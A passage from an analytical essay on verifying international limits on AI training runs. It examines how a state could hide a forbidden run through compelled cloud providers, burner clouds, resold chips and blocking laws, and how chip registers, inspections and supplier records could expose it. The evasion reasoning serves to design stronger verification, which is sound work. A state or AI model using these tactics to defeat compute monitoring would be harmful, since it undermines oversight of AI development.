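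The dispute shows that outsiders can change a host state's position on its gatekeepers if they can withhold something it values. It is weaker evidence about secret training, because China was protecting company records in general. Nobody has shown that China was hiding a violation it had ordered, and a state would presumably accept much greater losses to hide one.

The American law was also slow, because its ban applied only after a state had kept inspectors out for two consecutive years. That is enough time for 24 thirty-day training runs, one after another. A state could also avoid the ban indefinitely by letting inspectors in every second year. An AI agreement would need a deadline of days, and could treat the refusal itself as a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests such a rule and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent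 for presuming that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation.

### Ordered, tolerated and unauthorized violations

Governments can be involved in a violation to very different degrees, and a gatekeeper's usefulness varies accordingly.

If the head of government has ordered the run, the provider can do almost nothing to stop it. It can ask for the order in writing, which creates a record that a later government or an inspector might find. The telephone companies were in roughly this position, except that some could probably have refused and gone to court. Any remaining pressure has to come from people the state can't command, such as foreign suppliers, or can't fully control, such as the provider's engineers.

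Gatekeepers have much more freedom to refuse or report a favoured firm when the state merely tolerates it. Suppose the defence ministry has nothing to do with the invented company, but the company's main investor is the president's brother and no prosecutor will pursue it. Nobody has ordered the provider to serve the company or keep quiet. The provider won't be punished at home for serving it, so the decision depends on what the provider could lose abroad. If foreign authorities have a 10 per cent chance of tracing the run and could take $60 million from the provider's foreign business, its expected loss is $6 million, against a $3 million profit from the rental. It should refuse, unless it expects the brother to retaliate. If it has only $20 million abroad, its expected loss is $2 million and it will probably serve the company.

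A provider's reports are also more useful when the host government has ignored a violation than when it has ordered one. A government that ordered the violation will deny it, but one that only ignored it can blame the company and shut down the training run. That may be its least embarrassing option once a foreign government has the provider's usage records.

Most gatekeeping still works when a single agency acts without the rest of government, as long as the provider can reach the rest. The regulator still wants the violation stopped and can still punish the provider for assisting. But the provider often can't tell whom an official speaks for. In March 2004 the leaders of the US Justice Department refused to certify that the surveillance programme was lawful. The White House renewed it anyway with its own lawyer's signature, and the president agreed to changes only after senior officials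 prepared to resign. A carrier might have noticed the unfamiliar signature on its renewal letter that month, but it had no easy way of knowing about the dispute behind it.

The law implementing an AI agreement could help by making any national-security exemption invalid unless the AI regulator also signed it. A provider told by the defence ministry that it was exempt would then ask for the regulator's signature. This would expose the ministry if it were acting alone. If the regulator did sign, the provider would know that the violation had support beyond the ministry, and other governments might eventually learn who approved it.

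This protection can also disappear after the violation, if the government discovers what its agency has done and decides to keep the model and excuse everyone who helped.

### Courts, legislatures, foreign markets and employees

States are made up of people who disagree, and any of them can leak a secret. This is the best reason to doubt that a violating state will always get its way.

Courts did put pressure on the American carriers. Walker's refusal to dismiss the AT&T suit kept a multibillion-dollar claim alive for two years. He also ruled for the lawyers of an Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, who had learned of the surveillance from a classified document the government sent them by mistake. But the appeals court overturned their award in 2012 because the government had not consented to such suits. The Chinese audit dispute is even less encouraging. In 2014 an SEC judge barred the largest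 firms' Chinese affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months, but the bar never took effect because the firms appealed and then settled. A court that takes years to act won't interrupt a thirty-day run, so a provider would need access to an emergency judge who could suspend a government order within days.

Divided government was no more reliable. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress in 2008, and the Senate still passed a Republican president's immunity bill by 69 votes to 28. Opposition politicians may want a rival's violation exposed, but they may also want the intelligence, or fear that voters will blame them for the next attack. They could easily feel the same about an AI model that promised a military advantage. Congress did insist on some accountability. It did not bar suits against the government, and it ordered the agencies' inspectors general to review the programme.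 Their review gave the public a much fuller account in 2009, eight years after the surveillance began.

Foreign listings have the strongest record of the four. The threat to delist about 200 companies led to an inspection agreement within two years, after two decades of requests had failed. A hyperscaler that earns half its revenue abroad might also have more to fear from foreign governments than from its own. However, a state can choose which companies to expose to this pressure. In August 2022, two weeks before the inspection agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed, which may well be true, but leaving also put some of China's most sensitive companies beyond the reach of the new inspections. A state planning a secret run could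 choose a provider with no foreign customers or listings.

Employees exposed the programme and some of how it worked. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, tipped off the New York Times, and Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, produced documents about a secret room in San Francisco. But the first story appeared about fifty months after the programme started, and the newspaper had held it for about a year at the government's request.

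Time matters greatly here. Suppose that 20 people know about a forbidden run and that each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that at least one of them talks is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

in the first month, and more than 99.9 per cent over fifty months. If the state lets only five people know, the chance in the first month falls to 5 per cent. These odds are poor for stopping one short run and good for exposing a long programme of them. They also assume that people decide independently, whereas a colleague's arrest would probably silence the others.

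A good whistleblower programme could raise the monthly rate. Baker and colleagues regard such programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but unproven, because their success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They also consider ways to protect informants from state suppression. Besides a way to report, an engineer at a classified site needs a foreign government or international body willing to take in her family, and some assurance that the person receiving her report doesn't work for her own country's security service.

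### A register of who is computing what

Know-your-customer duties can help a violating state more than they constrain it. If the national regulator pools providers' records to catch training runs split across providers, the state learns who owns nearly every large customer on its territory, how many chip-hours each one uses, and for what stated purpose.

A state planning its own forbidden run could use these records to find clusters that will be idle and quietly requisition them. It could also learn that a foreign rival has recently doubled the computing power it rents, and send hackers after the data centre where the rival rents it. Or it could identify a university group that is testing models for political bias and ask the provider to drop the group as a customer. None of this requires access to customers' code, so the usual assurance that a provider records only metadata does little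 to address these risks.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information and centralize power. They suggest using technologies that reveal whether a customer complied but not what it was doing, and confining checks to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. This would spare most customers but miss the invented company, which needs only a thousand chips for a month. An agreement with a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to collect data on many more organizations or accept that some violators will escape notice.

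Who holds the records matters as much as how many there are. Providers could keep the detailed files and send the regulator only the names of customers above the threshold. An international body, rather than the regulator, could combine the providers' records, with customers' names encrypted so that it could read them only with the consent of several members. The host state might still order its providers to hand over their files, but it would have to approach each one, which would take longer and involve more people who might reveal the order.

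Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action that a verification system makes possible. Otherwise, a government could use the agreement's enforcement mechanisms to cut off competitors or critics as well as violators.

### Clean reports from compelled providers

A provider that can't report a violation may still have to file its routine reports. Suppose that the other members think there is a 20 per cent chance that the host state is hiding a forbidden run at a particular data centre, and that its provider then reports that all customers comply. If the provider is independent and would have reported a violation nine times in ten, the chance of a hidden run falls to

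$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

If the state would have forced the provider to report compliance whatever was happening, the report carries no information and the chance of a hidden run remains 20 per cent. Members that mistake a compelled provider for an independent one underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight. They may then cancel an inspection or move their intelligence officers to another country, which leaves them worse off than if they had received no report. If they think the provider is equally likely to be compelled or independent, they should put the chance at about 12 per cent.

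A provider's past honesty is a poor guide to whether it will accurately report violations by its own government. It may have reported forty private violators accurately over ten years because its government wanted them caught, but that government would interfere only with a report about its own training run. A better record also makes the provider more useful as cover, because others are more likely to believe it when it reports no violation.

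The audit dispute gives some idea of how much confidence people can misplace. American investors relied for years on the opinions of Chinese audit firms that no American inspector could examine. When the PCAOB published its first inspection reports in May 2023, it had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions, so the signed opinions had offered more assurance than the work justified. The deficiencies don't show that the accounts were false, and the eight audits are not a fair sample, because the inspectors chose them partly for their riskiness. When access began, Erica Williams, then the board's chair, warned against placing too much confidence in the inspections too. In a statement that the finance site Caproasia reprinted, she said nobody should take the announcement as "a clean bill of health" for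 the firms.

Providers could try to signal that they are under orders. Some American internet companies have regularly published statements that they have never received a secret demand for data, so that readers may infer they have received one if the statement disappears. Reddit's statement disappeared from its transparency report in 2016. A cloud provider could publish a similar statement about orders to host a run, but a state that can force it to stay silent may also be able to force it to keep publishing the statement.

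Other members can protect themselves better by checking reports against evidence the provider doesn't control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat. They propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and they expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for many kinds of claim. Much of the more advanced verification technology isn't ready, but they argue physical access can often take its place.

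The PCAOB's 2022 terms would suit such visits well. Inspectors would choose the sites themselves, see complete records and question any employee. A state could still hide a cluster the inspectors did not know about. But if it refused them entry to a site they had chosen, the other members would have good reason to ignore the provider's clean report.

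## Suppliers outside the violating state

A host state that controls its cloud providers and keeps inspectors out may still depend on companies abroad. It can remove every reason a domestic provider has to refuse or report a forbidden run, but it can't cancel a fine the Netherlands imposes on a Dutch company. Other governments can therefore order their own firms to stop supplying it.

A foreign supplier usually objects to the training run no more than a domestic one does. It refuses to supply the run because its own government would otherwise punish it, so one state is pressuring another through firms. The pressure lasts only while the supplier's government keeps enforcing it and the violator can't get the same chips or cloud services elsewhere.

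### What foreign suppliers can withhold

If the defence ministry behind the invented company already has the thousand accelerators it needs, foreign sellers can't affect this run by refusing to sell it more. If repair firms refuse too, and one chip in ten fails each year, the ministry will lose about nine chips during the thirty days and still have 729 after three years. Withholding repairs therefore reduces a country's stock of chips over several years but has little effect on a single run.

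A foreign cloud provider could end a run within minutes. But a state planning a secret run has good reason to keep it inside the country, so this power matters mainly for projects too large for the state's own chips.

Withholding manufacturing equipment takes the longest to have an effect, and the equipment is the hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips. After US lobbying, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any to China since 2019. Chinese foundries can still make accelerators with older machines, but at a higher cost and with more defects.

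The United States can also restrict foreign firms. Its foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made anywhere with US technology, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) explains. The rule can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American equipment. The commission, which advises Congress, warns that foreign governments may push back.

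An agreement that relied on foreign suppliers would constrain some members much more than others. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan could in principle order TSMC to stop making Nvidia's accelerators, but its government would be very unlikely to do so because Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence.

### Whether China can replace foreign chips

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Omdia had estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, together more than twice Kessler's figure for Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading accelerator, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The Huawei figures are a forecast and a plan, and they leave out other Chinese chipmakers.

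In October 2026, a B300 rack reportedly sold in China for nearly five times the international price, which suggests that domestic chips still couldn't replace the best foreign ones. However, this evidence comes from a single sale.

Output too low to supply a whole industry can still be enough for one forbidden run. A 910C has roughly 80 per cent of the peak speed of an H100, so about 1,250 of them could replace the invented company's thousand H100s. At 200,000 a year, Huawei would make that many in less than three days. Foreign suppliers could therefore limit how many very large clusters China builds, but they couldn't stop its government from training one model at 10^24 FLOP.

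Outside suppliers' leverage will probably shrink. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread beyond a few places at about the same time that chips with built-in meters could be developed and widely used. Withholding chips may also speed up that spread, because domestic manufacturers can sell to the customers whom outside suppliers refuse.

### Bank of Kunlun

Banking offers a longer record of outside pressure on state-owned firms. China chose Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to the state energy company CNPC, to handle payments for Iranian oil. The aim was to shield other Chinese banks from sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried in The Algemeiner's *Sources* (2018).

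On 31 July 2012 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) penalized Kunlun for serving Iranian banks under American sanctions. OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012) gave American banks ten days to close any correspondent accounts they held for Kunlun. Foreign banks use these accounts to make dollar payments. But according to a commentary on *OFAC iran FAQ 207*, Kunlun had never had such an account, so American banks had none to close.

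Kunlun kept processing Iranian payments for six years and began restricting them only in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and prepared to restore sanctions. The bank stopped taking euro payments from Iran in August and told clients that yuan payments would end on 1 November. A two-month pause left about $2 billion of payments waiting, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline*. In December the bank resumed Iranian business, but only for humanitarian and other goods that US sanctions allowed.

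CNPC, the bank's owner, had more to lose than the bank did. Chen, reporting for Reuters, found that CNPC had come to see the Iranian business as a liability and was lobbying Beijing to move it to smaller banks with little dollar business. Pedram Soltani of Iran's chamber of commerce also thought CNPC wanted to protect its interests in the American market. CNPC never confirmed this, but it would explain why the 2018 threat worked when the 2012 penalty had not.

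Even then, Kunlun still held the account into which Chinese oil companies paid about $18 billion a year for Iranian crude. Soltani expected other trade to move to exchange shops, which would split it into smaller transactions.

Other states could copy the reasoning behind the lobbying that Chen describes. A small bank with hardly any foreign business has little to lose from a foreign penalty, so it can accept payments that a large bank would refuse. Tom Keatinge, a financial-crime specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, calls this a "burner bank strategy" in Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*, which describes Chinese trade with Russia moving to smaller banks.

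The U.S.-China commission found the same division across Chinese finance. Large banks generally comply when they face a credible threat, while a separate network of smaller institutions serves sanctioned trade and loses little when the United States penalizes it. The network has also grown more capable. Iran's "shadow fleet" of tankers, which hide their ownership and movements, grew from about 70 ships in 2020 to nearly 550 in 2025, and many of them now also carry Russian oil.

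A state could set up a burner cloud, a small provider with enough chips for forbidden runs and no foreign customers. Outside governments could stop that provider from buying more foreign accelerators, but it would keep the ones it already had. If the provider's owner does business abroad, penalizing the owner would work better.

### Halkbank

Halkbank, a Turkish lender mostly owned by Turkey's sovereign wealth fund, had access to the American financial system. US prosecutors charged it in 2019 with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. They accused it of secretly moving $20 billion of restricted Iranian funds, partly by turning oil revenue into gold and inventing food shipments.

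Halkbank argued that, as a state-owned company, it was immune from prosecution in another country. The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says* reports that a trial judge rejected this argument in 2020 and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court sent part of the question back in 2023, the appeals court ruled against the bank again in 2024, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in October 2025. The precedent is encouraging for an AI agreement because a state-owned cloud provider couldn't count on immunity in American courts either.

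The prosecution then ended without a trial. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if Halkbank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside expert review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. The judge dismissed the indictment on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) notes that prosecutors had asked for a dismissal "with prejudice", which prevents them from bringing the same charges again. TRT World reports that the Treasury closed its own review without taking action.

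Prosecutors told the judge that Turkey had helped to negotiate the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 and the release of hostages. According to Banking Dive, they added that the State Department saw an American commitment to settle the case as an important part of those talks. A government could reasonably value the hostages' release above a fine, but the penalty then depended on what else the United States wanted from Turkey.

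Five Democratic senators criticized the settlement in *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They pointed out that the administration's other publicly announced agreements of this kind had included millions of dollars in fines or forfeiture, unless the defendant couldn't pay. They also asked whether foreign banks would now think they could break American sanctions as long as they pleased the president. The senators are the president's political opponents, but the terms support their concern, because the final settlement cost the bank less than the roughly $100 million Turkish officials had reportedly offered in September 2025.

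In the Halkbank case, a gold trader pleaded guilty, and a former executive of the bank served most of a 32-month sentence. Halkbank said that the settlement would widen its access to foreign banks, which suggests that the charges had restricted it. The prosecution burdened the bank and individuals for years, but no jury ever decided whether the bank itself had committed a crime.

### When obeying one state breaks another's law

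A foreign supplier can also face punishment for refusing. In May 2026 China used its "blocking rules" for the first time since it introduced them in 2021. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil. China's commerce ministry responded by banning anyone from recognizing, enforcing or complying with those sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China blocks U.S. sanctions on five Chinese firms* (2026).

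The order binds Chinese people and companies, including foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries, as well as foreigners in China, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains. A bank in Shanghai may break Chinese law if it closes a refinery's account to comply with American sanctions, but risks being sanctioned itself if it keeps the account open. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) lists insurers, shippers and suppliers among the others facing this conflict. Companies can apply for an exemption if obeying the order would cause exceptional hardship, according to Fortune (2026).

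China has other laws that could reach further. Two weeks after the blocking order, the justice ministry first used State Council Order 835, issued that April, when it condemned a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Debevoise thinks Order 835 arguably applies outside China too. Separate rules on supply-chain security allow trade restrictions, special levies and entry bans against foreign organizations whose discriminatory conduct seriously threatens Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A foreign chip vendor that refused Chinese customers might face such measures even if all its staff were abroad.

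The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with the American laws it lists, chiefly on Cuba and Iran. Companies can ask for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage their interests. American controls on AI chips aren't on the list, so a European data centre can follow the remote-access rule of November 2026 without breaking the statute.

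In one case under the statute, the supplier's position closely resembled a cloud provider's. Telekom Deutschland cut off telephone and internet service to the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli in 2018. The contract was worth about €2,000 a month, while Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests the company was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove it had some other reason.

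European companies mostly followed Washington anyway. The oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the same month the EU extended the statute to the restored sanctions. European governments also created a payment company to support trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. A firm facing two conflicting laws tends to obey the state that can harm it more, so blocking laws work best on firms that earn most of their money at home.

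A supplier can avoid part of this conflict by making the decision outside the blocking state. Suppose an American server builder has a repair workshop in Shenzhen, and China orders the workshop to keep serving a forbidden cluster. The technicians have to obey, but headquarters can still withhold the spare parts they need.

Members of an AI agreement could address the conflict by promising not to use blocking laws against firms that refuse service under the agreement. A state could break that promise, but firms have to know about a blocking order to follow it, so other members would probably learn about it quickly.

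### Checking the chips instead of asking the provider

Outside suppliers can put pressure on a state, but they often can't tell what it is doing with the chips it already has. Baker and colleagues list four things other members have to check: that a state's models and their outputs were produced as it claims, that the models, data and code it declares have the required properties, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no data centres or large scattered collections of chips are hidden.

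For the last task, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A search for one large data centre could also fail if the state trained its model across several small ones.

An international register could record each accelerator's serial number when it leaves the factory. Suppose the register shows that 500,000 were shipped to a country, and the country can prove it scrapped 9,000. Inspectors should then find 491,000. If they find only 488,000, the missing 3,000 would be just 0.6 per cent of the total but enough for three clusters like the invented company's.

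Inspectors could notice this without counting every chip. If they picked 500 serial numbers at random from the register and asked to see those chips, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. They have to pick from the register because a sample of machines in the building would never include a missing one. Some missing chips might just be lost, so finding one missing would be a reason to investigate further.

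The register can cover chips made in foreign factories without the host state's help. A country with its own foundries could leave some of its production off the register unless it let monitors into them. China would be the most important case, and its domestic output is growing.

Inspectors in data centres need much more cooperation from the host state, which has to issue visas, admit them at short notice and let them test the machines in case some are fakes like those alleged in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors need to know which chips should be at each site, while BIS's existing records mostly show what exporters have shipped.

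Inspectors could also install equipment that shows what known chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure power use and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Both sides would examine the equipment first, because the host would fear spying and the other members would fear tampering. Most of this equipment isn't ready for use. Scher and Thiergart think one of the more promising options is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run.

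Suppliers' records can be used to check the register. An H100 uses five stacks of high-speed memory, which comes from a handful of manufacturers. If a chip designer reports 100,000 such chips but memory makers in other countries sold it 600,000 stacks, the extra stacks would be enough for 20,000 more chips. Some may be spares or defective, but the designer should be able to account for them. This comparison can be made without the violating state's help as long as the suppliers are elsewhere. It becomes much harder after a resale inside that state, where Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips may be impractical without formal cooperation from its government.

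| Method | What it can show | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Register from manufacture | How many accelerators the country should have | Nothing for imported chips, but access to any domestic foundries |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether registered chips are present and working | Visas, entry at short notice and permission to test machines |
| Monitoring devices | What known chips are doing | Permission to install the devices and leave them undisturbed |
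| Comparing foreign suppliers' records | Chips missing from the register | Nothing until a buyer resells inside the country |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of a site's work | Access to staff, and a promise not to punish them |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | No permission, though the state will try to prevent it |

Baker and colleagues think states may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but sharing it as proof is harder. A government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a hidden cluster, and other members may suspect it of inventing the evidence. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification as a whole needs "some participation from monitored countries". A state that refuses to participate at all can still hide a training run, but it can't claim that the other members have checked its compliance.

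### Making the state answer for its providers

Under the general law of state responsibility, a state isn't automatically responsible for what companies on its territory do. Under the usual tests, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental authority or acting under the state's instructions, direction or control. State ownership alone isn't enough. If a defence ministry secretly instructed a company, other governments might never be able to prove it.

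An AI agreement could remove the need for this proof. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to supervise them. A similar clause could make every member responsible for any unlicensed training run on its territory. Other members would only have to show that the run took place. Blaming the cloud provider would no longer help the host state, and its government would have a reason to watch its own ministries.

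This method needs the host state to consent when it joins and to accept that somebody else will judge disputes. It doesn't find violations, so it depends on the register and inspections for evidence. It also needs a penalty that affects the state itself, such as a halt to all accelerator shipments until inspectors can enter the site. A halt would hurt the country's honest developers too, and they would probably press their government to let the inspectors in.

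The government imposing such a penalty might later want something else from the violator, as the United States did from Turkey. The agreement could set the penalty in advance and require the consent of several members to lift it, so that no single government could trade it away.
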